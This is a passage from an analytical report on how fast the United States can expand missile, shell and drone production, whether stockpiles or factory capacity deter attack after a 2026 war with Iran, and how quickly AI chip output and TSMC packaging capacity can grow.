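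Orders grew much faster, with the Army ordering 6,792 combat rockets for itself and foreign customers in the 2022 batch, 10,002 in the next and 14,004 in the one after. More than a year after the Pentagon announced a rate of 1,167 a month, or about 14,000 a year, Lockheed Martin's *Accelerating Production to Meet Growing Demand* (2025) still described the company as completing its ramp to that rate. In an undated Defense Daily article, *Lockheed Has Reached Production Goal To Build 14,000 GMLRS Annually*, a company official confirms that it reached the rate. The 40 percent increase is therefore probably a fair measure of added capacity, but it overstates the growth in deliveries to armies by 2024.

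### How much do four missiles prove?

Loidolt acknowledges that his cases are not a random sample and are not perfectly comparable. Age could also explain the differences, because the newer the missile, the faster its production grew. A newer design has more parts still on sale and more workers who remember how to build it. The effects of age and purchasing are hard to separate, since suppliers drop old parts when nobody orders them. Output of the ordinary 155 mm artillery shell rose by 178 percent even though its design is older than any of the four missiles, but the shell has no chips to become obsolete.

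"Purchases before the crisis" also includes both orders that keep a production line running and investment that expands it. Javelin had the orders but little of the investment, and its output rose by only 14 percent. PAC-3 had both. With one missile of each kind, this comparison can only suggest that keeping a line running at its minimum rate avoids a four-year restart but does not make rapid growth possible.

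The comparison also stops in 2024, too early to judge factories and test equipment that the government paid for in 2022 and 2023. Javelin capacity was 2,400 a year in October 2025, and Lockheed Martin planned to raise it to 3,960 by late 2026, an increase of 65 percent. Loidolt accepts that wartime investments may still raise output. His evidence supports the narrower claim that prewar decisions largely determined output for the first two years. An army depends most on its stockpile during those early years of a war.

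### What held production back

Many of the obstacles stem from unstable orders. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Washington think tank CSIS, told Federal News Network that after the Cold War the United States expected short regional wars and set up its arms industry to produce efficiently at peacetime rates. The services preferred to spend on ships and aircraft, which stay visible for 30 years, rather than on missiles, which go into a bunker. As in 1940, companies hesitate to build factories for orders that may end with the war, though they sometimes expand before they have a contract. Lockheed Martin began expanding PAC-3 missile capacity towards 650 a year with its own money more than a year before it won an Army contract for the work (Lockheed Martin, 2024).

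With so little steady business, many suppliers left the industry or merged. Loidolt cites a US government study of 35 important munitions in which 98 percent of the critical components from lower-level suppliers had only one source. If one of these companies has a fire, goes bankrupt or decides to stop making its part, every production line that uses the part stops. The Pentagon often does not know who these suppliers are until it commissions an investigation.

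Solid rocket motors caused problems for all four missiles. The motors have few civilian customers, so demand rises and falls with missile orders. By one estimate, their raw materials and components come from about 1,000 lower-level suppliers. Northrop Grumman and L3Harris dominate the American industry. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* describes several new entrants, including Anduril, which opened a motor factory in Mississippi in 2025 and expected to reach 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. The Pentagon has also committed $1 billion to an equity stake in L3Harris's missile business, even though it wants the newcomers to compete with that business.

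Weapons often contain commercial chips that manufacturers sell for only a few years, though the weapon may stay in service for decades. The programme can buy a lifetime supply before production ends, but this is expensive and does not work for parts that deteriorate in storage. Otherwise it has to redesign the component and test it again, which takes too long in a crisis. The Stinger programme had to redesign a detector in the missile's seeker, and the Army told Janes that it expected the first missiles with the new part in 2026. GMLRS has the same problem even though its production line is busy. The Department of Defense warned that manufacturers could not make the rocket's current guidance set beyond 2027, so engineers were preparing an interim version and then a replacement.

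Some of the parts in short supply were simple. GMLRS rockets are shipped in and fired from containers that hold six, and for years the programme had reused containers from an older rocket that the Army was dismantling. The programme expected to run out of these old containers in late 2024, so it had to restart a production line for new ones to keep making rockets.

Skilled workers and test equipment limited how quickly existing plants could grow. Loidolt suspects that skilled labour takes longer to obtain than any other input. In Defense One's *Why It's Hard to Double GMLRS Production* (2023), a Lockheed representative named machine tools and test equipment as the biggest obstacle. A plant cannot ship missiles faster than it can test them, so an extra shift on the assembly line raises output only if the test stations have spare capacity. Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence* reports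 that one new station at the Javelin factory can check four seekers at once instead of one.

The Pentagon had known about most of these problems for 40 years. After Proud Saber, a mobilisation exercise in 1982, it concluded that a six-month surge would bring only a "negligible increase in production" because of slow-to-make components, a lack of specialised equipment and reliance on single suppliers. Libicki's later, more optimistic estimate assumed that the government had bought the equipment and those components in advance. Events after 2022 fit both findings reasonably well.

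### Is it worth keeping a line warm?

In a May 2026 article, Loidolt recommends that the Pentagon fund continuous production of selected missiles as part of military readiness. At present, the services can cut these purchases whenever they need money for something else. He also wants contracts to include *surge clauses*, which give the government an option to speed up deliveries. He asks Congress to let the Pentagon stockpile slow-to-make parts before ordering the missiles that will use them. Exercises could test these measures by having a factory produce a missile or component at the faster rate.

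The Stinger missile shows why production lines go idle. The Army sensibly stopped buying Stingers because its depots were full, it could extend the life of the missiles it had, and it was developing a successor. Without new orders, the country lost much of its ability to replace those missiles. A large stockpile can therefore reduce production capacity unless the government keeps buying missiles it does not immediately need.

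Those missiles go into the reserve, so they are not wasted. The U.S. Army planned a four-year GMLRS contract with a guaranteed minimum of 4,500 rockets a year, about a third of the factory's maximum rate. One main version has a shelf life of 15 years, so buying the minimum every year could sustain a reserve of up to 67,500 unexpired rockets if the Army fired none. The four-year contract was only 2.5 percent cheaper than four annual ones, so the main argument for it is that suppliers can plan and invest. If the Army took only the minimum, foreign customers could use some of the remaining capacity. Their orders keep a production line busy at less cost to American taxpayers, but in a crisis all the customers want their missiles at the same time.

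Stinger production will also have to rely on such sales. Raytheon (2026) plans to double production with European partners. Diehl Defence of Germany will make the guidance section, and final assembly will take place in the Netherlands. Adding suppliers in a second region reduces dependence on single sources only if they can make the parts that are scarce in the first.

### Shells and drones

Artillery shells had fewer of these problems. The United States made 14,400 155 mm shells a month in 2022 and 40,000 by September 2024. It planned to reach 100,000 by the end of 2025, which required much faster growth. But each shell also needs a propelling charge, and according to Militarnyi's *The Pentagon reported on the increase in ammunition production*, output of charges rose only from 14,494 to 18,000 a month. If one charge fires one shell, more than half of the new shells each month needed charges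 from storage or another country. Counting shells alone would then greatly overstate how much more an army could fire.

European production also rose slowly at first. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells in the year to March 2024 but had delivered about half by then. Russia was making far more, around 250,000 artillery munitions a month by NATO officials' estimate in early 2024, though that figure probably covers more types than the American count. Russia could do this partly because it devotes so much of its economy to the war. In 2025 it spent 7.5 percent of its national income on defence, according to CSIS, compared with 3.1 percent in the United States, and the real Russian share is probably higher.

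Small drones are the clearest exception to Loidolt's rule. Ukraine's workshops could grow from very low output to two million drones a year because they assembled them from commercial parts. They needed no rocket motors and few specialised suppliers, so they did not have to revive a dormant supply chain. Prewar purchases seem to matter most for weapons whose parts have no other market.

The United States is now trying to buy drones in a similar way. Its Drone Dominance Program, which began in December 2025, has $1.1 billion to buy about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027, or roughly $3,200 each. That many drones is less than a fifth of what Ukraine makes in a year. Drones can also replace only some missiles. The Army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptors for less than $10,000 each to shoot down slow attack drones, but stopping a ballistic missile still takes something like a Patriot.

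### The 2026 production plans

The war with Iran used up many American interceptors and long-range missiles, and in 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements lasting up to seven years to make more. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts, CSIS, August 2026) compares the plans with their funding. Production capacity for PAC-3 MSE interceptors is supposed to grow from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. Capacity would rise from 96 to 400 a year for THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at higher altitudes.

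| Missile | Planned capacity per year | US request, fiscal 2026 | US request, fiscal 2027 | Main contract by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | 2,000 | 341 | 3,203 | up to $58.6 billion |
| THAAD | 400 | 37 | 857 | up to $35 billion |
| Tomahawk | over 1,000 | 57 | 1,049 | $22.9 billion |

The Pentagon asked for more of each of the two interceptors in a single year than factories are due to make in a year even after the ramp. Factories now make 600 PAC-3s a year, and about half go to other countries, so the 2027 request alone would take more than ten years to fill at the current rate. The planned ramp would shorten this a lot, but it is not especially fast. Output would grow from 600 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030, or about 35 percent a year, which means doubling every 28 months. The doubling time for American and European shells was 16 months in Epoch AI's collection of past ramps.

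There are also several stages between setting a production target and building the missiles. The first is a framework agreement, in which the government says how much it intends to buy and the company promises to expand. The agreement provides no money, but a company may invest because of it. Lockheed has committed more than $9 billion to new capacity, and listed companies with framework agreements reported 31 percent more capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Some of that spending went into civilian business, because the total includes all of Boeing and Honeywell Aerospace.

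Next, Congress has to provide the money. Its 2026 budget allowed multiyear purchases of eight types of missile, including the three in the table. For 2027, however, the Pentagon put 2,936 of the 3,203 PAC-3s it requested in a separate spending bill, whose passage was uncertain in August. Without that bill, the request falls to 267, fewer than the year before. Defense Daily reported that members of both chambers' appropriations committees were sceptical of funding $350 billion of the defence budget through a separate bill.

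Signed contracts are the firmest evidence so far, and companies kept signing them through the autumn. The $58.6 billion for PAC-3 is a ceiling, and most of it comes from an undefinitised contract of July 2026. In September L3Harris received a $4.7 billion deal to help raise interceptor production (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). In October Lockheed awarded Boeing $14.7 billion to triple its output of PAC-3 seekers (Singsit, 2026, *Boeing nets $14.7bn contract to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*), six months after the framework agreement for the same work. Production will span seven years (Barrett, 2026, *Boeing locks in 7-year deal to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*). Another contract, reported on 17 November, is to make more rocket motors (Singsit, 2026, *Northrop Grumman secures $1.6bn PAC-3 MSE propulsion order*).

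These sums should not be added to the $58.6 billion, because Lockheed pays at least some of its suppliers out of its own contract. They fund seekers and rocket motors, the two components whose production Loidolt found hardest to expand in the earlier PAC-3 ramp. If either falls behind, the new assembly capacity will stand idle.

Far fewer missiles are delivered. Lockheed expected to make a little over 600 PAC-3s in 2025, its highest annual total at that point. Manufacturing lead times for the main missiles run from 25 to 51 months, so an order placed in November 2026 would normally arrive between the end of 2028 and early 2031. Companies can bring some deliveries forward by finishing work already on the line, but most 2026 contracts will do little for a war that begins in 2027.

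The Pentagon hopes to get missiles sooner by buying cheaper ones. In May 2026 it signed framework agreements for about 10,000 ground-launched cruise missiles by the start of 2030, and Anduril is due to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. A Tomahawk, by comparison, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. The Air Force wants over 27,000 low-cost air-launched cruise missiles within five years, at about $218,000 each. Missiles costing less than $600,000 make up 49 percent of the units in the Pentagon's 2027 request and more than 70 percent in its plans for 2031.

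The cheaper missiles are designed to avoid some of the old obstacles. For its new low-cost interceptor, the Army is splitting the missile into sections and buying the rights to each design, so that it can bring in another manufacturer if one falls behind. The schedules for the cheaper missiles are less certain than those for Patriot. CSIS noted in mid-2026 that they were not yet in production, and several of the companies have never built anything at this scale. Some of the weapons may also be much less effective than the ones they supplement, in which case a count of missiles would exaggerate the gain.

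## Is it stored weapons or factory capacity that deters an attack?

A country deters an attack by convincing its rival that the attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. Defence analysts disagree about whether the rival judges this mainly by the weapons the country has stored or by what its factories could make during a long war. The question became urgent for the United States in 2026, after it had used up much of its stock of advanced missiles in the war with Iran and most replacements were still years away.

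### The case for reserves

A short war ends before factories can respond. *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that the think tank CSIS ran 24 times. *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict* (Jones, 2023) reports that American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks. About 450 of these were Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs), which aircraft can launch at an invasion fleet from beyond the reach of Chinese air defences. The Americans used up their LRASMs within the first week in every run.

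A new LRASM takes nearly two years to build, so missiles ordered on the first day of the war would arrive far too late. Because Taiwan is an island, a Chinese blockade could also keep out weapons the United States already has but stores elsewhere.

In November 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party ran another war game with CSIS. American forces in the Pacific started with the 440 LRASM anti-ship missiles they were expected to have by 2028, and these lasted three to seven days. According to JINSA, the factory normally makes 60 a year, or about one a week. Doubling its output would have added about one missile before the stock ran out.

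The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most of the 24 runs even though LRASMs ran out, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. The game is therefore better evidence that a small reserve raises losses than that it leads to defeat. It also starts after China has decided to invade, so it can't show how many additional missiles would have changed that decision.

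The war with Iran showed how quickly real stocks can fall. JINSA estimates what American forces fired in the first 39 days, what they had left and what they would need:

| Missile | Fired at Iran or its missiles | Left | Required | Years to reach requirement, with planned ramp | Years at normal production rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 (Patriot) | 1,200 | 1,100 | 4,200 | 4 | 5 |
| THAAD | 200 | 184 | 700 | 4 | 11 |
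| Tomahawk | 850 | 2,250 | 2,975 | 3.5 | 3 |
| JASSM-ER, an air-launched cruise missile | 1,100 | 1,500 | 3,850 | 6 | 7 |

JINSA sets the requirement at 3.5 times what the United States fired at Iran: 2 times for a war with China, 1 time for a smaller war elsewhere, and 0.5 times to deter a third country while factories refill the depots. Its estimates of how long it would take to reach the requirement are rough. The Tomahawk estimate is longer with the planned production increase than without it, and the two JASSM-ER estimates differ even though JINSA knows of no planned increase for that missile. The Patriot estimate seems to assume that the United States gets every missile the factory makes. About half go to other countries, so reaching the requirement at the normal production rate would take nearly ten years.

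JINSA's rule sets munitions requirements by multiplying what the United States fired at Iran, so it can miss what a different war would need. In CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park note that American forces fired few or no long-range anti-ship missiles (LRASMs) at Iran. The rule would therefore call for almost no LRASMs, the missiles that ran out first in the war games. Its requirement for JASSMs may also be too low. JINSA expects a six-week war with China to use 2,200 JASSM-ERs, while the CSIS game used about 4,000 missiles of the JASSM family in three weeks.

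The stock figures are uncertain too, because the Pentagon keeps its inventories secret. For CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, Cancian and Park added up about 20 years of deliveries from budget documents, took off 5 percent for training and testing, and subtracted reported use. Other estimates differ. In August 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* put the remaining stock at fewer than 830 Patriot and 280 THAAD interceptors, which is fewer Patriots but more THAADs than JINSA estimated in July. In November, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) still described a few types as critically short.

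### The case for capacity

Benjamin Jensen (2026) argues in CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* that a rival will also ask what happens after the first month. He calls this idea "deterrence by capacity".

Jensen starts from the standard view that a state attacks when it expects to gain more than it loses. He asks how the attacker's expected payoff changes as the war goes on, whereas much of the theory treats a crisis as a single battle. If the defender has excellent weapons but few of them, the attacker takes heavy losses for about 30 days. Then the defender's missiles run low, the attacker's losses fall, and its expected payoff rises until the war looks worthwhile. An attacker that foresees this will plan to survive the first month and outlast the defender. If the defender can keep replacing and repairing its weapons, the attacker's expected payoff stays negative however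 long the war lasts.

Jensen therefore treats capacity as a coefficient that multiplies the deterrent effect of good weapons, a reputation for using them, and clear warnings. He gives no value for it, and his chart of payoffs over time illustrates the argument but is not based on measurements.

Suppose an attacker values victory at 100 and must fight for six months to win. It loses 60 a month while the defender is firing at its full rate, but only 5 a month once the defender's best missiles are gone.

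| Defender's supplies | Attacker's losses | Attacker's net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One month's reserve, no new production in time | 85 | +15 |
| Two months' reserve, no new production in time | 140 | −40 |
| One month's reserve, then factories that sustain half the initial losses | 210 | −110 |
| One month's reserve, and a new factory that delivers from month seven | 85 | +15 |

The factories in the third row deter best, but doubling the reserve is also enough to deter an attack. The new factory has no effect on a six-month war, however much it eventually makes. Jensen counts stockpiles as part of capacity, so he is arguing for endurance. His argument supports factories over stockpiles only if the factories can deliver before the attacker expects to win.

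Factories can't deliver nearly enough Patriot and THAAD interceptors. JINSA's scenario for China uses 2,400 PAC-3s in six weeks, or 400 a week. The planned rate of 2,000 a year by 2030 is about 38 a week, less than a tenth of that. Covering half of the use, as in the example, would take five times the factory capacity the Pentagon is paying for. So these factories would matter mainly in a war that slowed down after the opening weeks, or in preparing for the next war.

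A planned production increase can also give a rival a reason to attack early. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) describes a "window of vulnerability" that lasts until American stocks have recovered and then reached the levels war planners want. A rival that believes the production plans for 2030 expects its chances to be worse by then. The contracts may therefore help deter a war in 2031 but make an attack in 2028 more tempting.

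The idea that production deters predates Jensen's version of it. CNAS, another Washington think tank, published Stacie Pettyjohn and Hannah Dennis's *Production Is Deterrence* in 2023. The study examined whether the Pentagon was buying the right guided weapons to counter China and Russia. It described rising purchases of long-range and anti-ship missiles, which fill depots and keep factories busy. CNAS's *The Pentagon Isn't Buying Enough Ammo* (2024) credits the slogan to William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, who used it in late 2023. The next budget request for the main guided weapons was $1.2 billion lower. Foreign governments can read American budgets, so a promise of future production convinces them only to the extent that it is funded.

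### Delays, storage costs and visibility

The main objection to relying on factory capacity is the delay. *Last Rounds?* estimates that about 52 months pass between a budget proposal and delivery of the last missile it pays for. Defenders of capacity can correctly reply that a busy factory already has missiles in progress, and that the delay is a reason to invest before a crisis. But these points support relying on factories that are already running, not on plans to build new ones.

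Large reserves are expensive to build, and the missiles in them expire. The 2,350 JASSM-ERs that JINSA considers missing would cost about $6.1 billion at $2.6 million each, a sixth of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for missiles and munitions. If missiles last 20 years, as CSIS assumes, maintaining a reserve of 4,200 PAC-3s takes about 210 new ones a year, and maintaining 700 THAADs takes 35.

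Those orders could help keep a production line open, but they would use only about a tenth of the capacity planned for each missile. Once its depots were full, the United States would need foreign customers, another war or continued overbuying to keep the expanded factories busy. Otherwise they could fall idle, as the Stinger line did.

Some weapons stop being useful long before they expire. In CSIS's *Industrial Athleticism*, Alek Jovovic and A.J. Dilts write that small radio-controlled drones quickly became less effective in Ukraine, where both sides turned to versions that resist jamming or trail a fibre-optic cable. Drones stockpiled for a war in 2030 might likewise be the wrong kind by then. Jovovic and Dilts recommend storing enough drones for the first months of a war and spending the rest of the money on designs, tools and factories.

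Another difference is that new plants and long contracts are public, while the number of missiles in a depot is secret. Secrecy might hide a weakness, but a larger reserve deters a rival only if the rival learns about it. In practice, outsiders can estimate the stocks from budget documents, and newspapers published estimates in 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, called this a "dangerous moment" because rivals might doubt that the United States could deter them. Park was less worried in May. The CSIS analysis held that the remaining stocks could still deter an attack in the western Pacific, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Analysis Finds Iran War Significantly Depleted Munition Storage* (2026). That seems reasonable for a naval invasion, since the Iran war used few anti-ship missiles, although stocks of those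 missiles were already small before the war. Neither Panetta's view nor the CSIS analysis rests on evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

### Does the United States need a larger arsenal?

Jennifer Kavanagh, a defence analyst who favours a more limited American role abroad, argued in *Why the United States Doesn't Need an "Arsenal for Democracy"* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2023) that returning to wartime production would be an expensive overcorrection. She argued that American forces would use less artillery than Ukraine because they fight differently, and that a permanent war footing could feed an arms race and make leaders more willing to fight. Taiwan was waiting for anti-ship missiles partly because Saudi Arabia was ahead of it in the queue, and she argued that changing the order of deliveries would be faster than building a factory. She still wanted the government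 to stockpile key components and make existing production lines more flexible.

Kavanagh's argument relied partly on American industry being able to surge production when necessary. She expected Javelin production to double by the end of 2023 and shell production to reach 90,000 a month by the end of 2024, but both grew much more slowly. Her better example was the bombing campaign against Islamic State, after which manufacturers made about 400 percent more short- and medium-range guided weapons than planned between 2017 and 2019. This suggests that industry can increase production of simple weapons more easily than of complex ones.

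Her point about queues still holds, and Jensen partly agrees. He wants large foreign sales to come with an assessment of how they would expand production, because sales that don't expand it just lengthen the wait for the same output.

By August 2026 Kavanagh thought the reserve was too small for a war with China, though large enough to keep fighting Iran. In The American Conservative's *The Real Munitions Shortage Transcends the Iran War*, she blames the shortage on years of commitments that exceeded American means, and recommends reducing those commitments. In *The Real Reason There's a Munitions Shortage*, Hartung (2026) blames arms sales and military interventions, and opposes expanding production to support more of them.

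The missile defence figures support Kavanagh's argument. She counts more than 3,000 Chinese ballistic missiles against about 800 remaining Patriots. According to JINSA, American doctrine is to fire two interceptors at each incoming missile, so 800 Patriots could engage 400 missiles. Even the 4,200 Patriots that JINSA wants could engage only 2,100. China would not aim every missile at a target that Patriots protect, and the United States has other interceptors, but it is unlikely to keep up with China's missiles by buying Patriots alone.

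Reducing commitments would make the existing reserve last longer regardless of factory output, but it would also change the goal. A government that still intends to defend Taiwan has to decide what to buy, and cutting other commitments will not produce the anti-ship missiles that ran out in the war games.

### Combining the two

Most of the proposals combine reserves with production. JINSA describes the reserve as a bridge that has to last while factories replace what the war has used. It also wants the government to keep paying for production between crises, so that the reserve doesn't have to last as long. How much of each weapon a country should store then depends on how long that weapon takes to replace.

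The case for a large reserve is strongest for ballistic missile interceptors. They take years to make, and *Last Rounds?* finds no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard Missiles. For attacks on ground targets, the United States has much cheaper options. A 1,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and delivers the same payload as a $2.6 million JASSM, but an aircraft has to carry it close to the target.

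American forces fired many expensive long-range missiles in the first days of the campaign in Iran, then switched mostly to cheaper, shorter-range weapons after destroying Iranian air defences. The expensive missiles were therefore most valuable at the start, when they could only come from stockpiles. In a war with China, whose air defences are much stronger, the switch might come later or not at all, so the supply of expensive missiles would have to last longer.

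Cheap long-range drones might fill part of this gap. The American LUCAS, a copy of an Iranian design, costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles. About 74 of them cost as much as one JASSM and together carry almost three times its payload. But each drone's warhead weighs only 40 pounds, so even 74 of them may not destroy a target that requires a single large explosion.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) nevertheless calls such weapons the most viable way to deter China, because factories can make them quickly and in large numbers. The Council's *CFR Report Takeaways* urges the United States to concentrate on them for the next two years, since replacing expensive missiles will take much longer. This is probably the best available short-term use of new production, but it does little for missile defence.

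Jovovic and Dilts suggest another combination, in which the government stores half-finished missiles and adds their sensors when a crisis begins. The parts that take longest to make would already be in the warehouse, and the electronics would be up to date. But sensors can also be slow to make. Seekers, the sensors that guide missiles to their targets, were among the parts that held back missile production after 2022, and the stored missiles would be useless until factories could supply them.

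### What would count as evidence?

Deterrence is hard to test because success means no attack happens. If China doesn't invade Taiwan in the next few years, the reason may be American missiles, American factories, or neither. Jones lists other considerations for Beijing, including the readiness of its own forces, Taiwan's willingness to fight and political conditions in China.

In the clearest recent case, the United States was the potential attacker. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a shortage of interceptors reportedly persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July 2026. If so, Iran deterred the attack because it could hit back and the United States had too few interceptors in stock to defend against that. The Pentagon had already signed agreements to multiply interceptor production, but those missiles did not exist yet. This supports the case for reserves,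 although it rests on press reports and the administration has denied that there is a shortage. It is weaker evidence on whether Iran's stockpile or its production deterred the attack, because Iran had missiles in storage and, as Jensen points out, also kept making new ones under bombardment.

There is some historical evidence that factory capacity deters attack. The Hoover Institution finds no good example, apart from the late Cold War, of a country using a technological lead alone to deter a great power with a stronger arms industry. But this shows only that better technology rarely makes up for weaker industry, not that strong industry deters. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, which had far more industry, hoping to win early victories and negotiate before American production could decide the war. An attacker that expects a short war has little reason to fear factories that would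 take years to affect the fighting.

Records of how potential attackers reason would be much better evidence than the outcomes. War plans and intelligence estimates could show whether Chinese officers consider only the missiles already in the Pacific or also what the United States could deliver in the second year of a war. Historians could look for the same distinction in records of past wars and of cases where a government considered attacking but decided not to.

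The timing of Chinese pressure on Taiwan offers a weaker test. American missile stocks fell sharply in the spring of 2026, and most of the new missiles will arrive towards the end of the decade. If China responds mainly to stocks, the pressure should be greatest before they arrive. If it responds mainly to capacity, the pressure should ease as the new factories open, even before stocks recover. Many other things will change in those years, so even a clear pattern would be only weak evidence.

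## How fast can the world make more AI chips?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles about every nine months. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published this estimate in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The Pentagon's plan for Patriot interceptors would double output every 28 months, while American fighter production in the Second World War doubled about every eight months. This comparison makes chip production seem to grow faster than it does, because total computing power also rises when chips get faster.

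Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year included that boom because it measured growth from 2022. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

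Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates unit sales from revenue, prices and media reports. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI converts these estimates to H100-equivalents using each chip's specified peak speed, which can differ a lot from its speed on real work.

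### More chips or better chips?

Adding up the central estimates in Epoch AI's quarterly table shows how much of one year's growth came from better chips:

| | July–September 2024 | July–September 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 20% |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 186% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.60 | 1.44 | 138% |

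The number of chips grew by only a fifth, while the average chip became more than twice as fast. Nvidia had switched most of its sales to the Blackwell generation, whose chips each count as about 2.5 H100s.

This understates how much factories mattered. In 2024 about 600,000 of the chips were old Google and Amazon models a fifth as fast as an H100, and a year later both companies had stopped adding them. Excluding those models, the number of chips grew by 64 percent. Better chips also require more factory output per chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 141 on the older H200.

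Growth in AI compute can also be split into growth in spending and in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold, though the estimates for compute and performance per dollar cover slightly different periods. The improvement was uneven, with performance per dollar hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

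The share of compute growth that comes from making more chips, rather than more powerful ones, changes from quarter to quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 percent in number and doubled in total compute, so most of that increase came from additional chips.

A government that wants more AI compute quickly can do little to speed up the growth that comes from better chip designs, because a new generation isn't available until its designers finish it. The government would have to increase the number of chips instead.

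### From wafer to finished chip

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to arrive in time for packaging. By these estimates, chips shipped in 2025 contained processors made between roughly September 2024 and August 2025.

Four months is short compared with the 25 to 51 months that manufacturers need for the main American missiles. If TSMC and the memory makers had spare capacity, they could respond to an emergency order within half a year. In 2026 they had almost none, so a large increase depended on new factories.

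### How long does a new fab take?

A fab begins as a shell around a *clean room*, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Engineers then install and calibrate the machines, run test wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) until the results are consistent, and send samples to customers for approval. Many early chips do not work. The share that works is called the *yield*. Raising it from 50 to 80 percent, for example, would increase the output of working chips by 60 percent without new machines.

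TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts", SemiWiki reports. A new fab would therefore take three to five years to reach full output. Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to build fabs, and he has an interest in discouraging competitors, but TSMC's own record is consistent with his answer.

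TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, a year later. Both reached volume production in late 2024, so Arizona took about three and a half years and Kumamoto a little over two and a half. The country explains only part of the difference, because Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips, which are close to the most advanced, while Kumamoto uses older, specialised processes (Kumamoto's starting date is from Futu's summary of a TSMC earnings call). Chinese fabs are a separate case because export controls limit which machines they can buy.

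Older data suggest that a fab's location has only a modest effect on how long it takes to build. John VerWey examined 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020 and found that the time from construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years depending on the region, a gap of about seven months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, uses his figures. However, many of the fabs he studied were simpler than today's, and a fab that has started production is still far from full output.

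TSMC's next fabs for its 3-nanometre process, which is used to make the newest AI processors, are due in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. The company is building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Its forecast of how many machines it would buy nearly doubled within six months, according to a Taiwanese news story cited in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026).

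These delays force manufacturers to bet on demand several years ahead. If compute sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be 16 times as large after three years and almost 100 times as large after five. If the boom ended, a new fab could stand half empty.

Chipmakers are cautious about expanding because they have overbuilt before. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to make sure of getting some, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that did not exist. Repeated gluts have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) attributes much of the present shortage to this caution. Despite the AI boom, TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which limits what they can make now.

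### How the bottleneck moves

Compute sales more than doubled every year even though fabs take so long to build. Better chip designs account for part of the growth. AI companies also bought a larger share of the processors that existing fabs could make, and TSMC added packaging capacity much faster than anyone can build fabs.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Doubling time since the previous row |
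|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 9 months |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 13 months |
| 2026 (estimate) | 130,000 | 13 months |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 | 24 months |

The doubling times use the middle of each range. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used industry estimates for the years to 2025. The later figures are less certain and come from another Taiwanese story, summarised in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The last doubling time also assumes that TSMC reaches its target at the end of 2028. Even so, packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, less time than it takes to build most fabs.

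Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). As TSMC expanded packaging capacity, memory became the scarcer input. Over 2025, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output.

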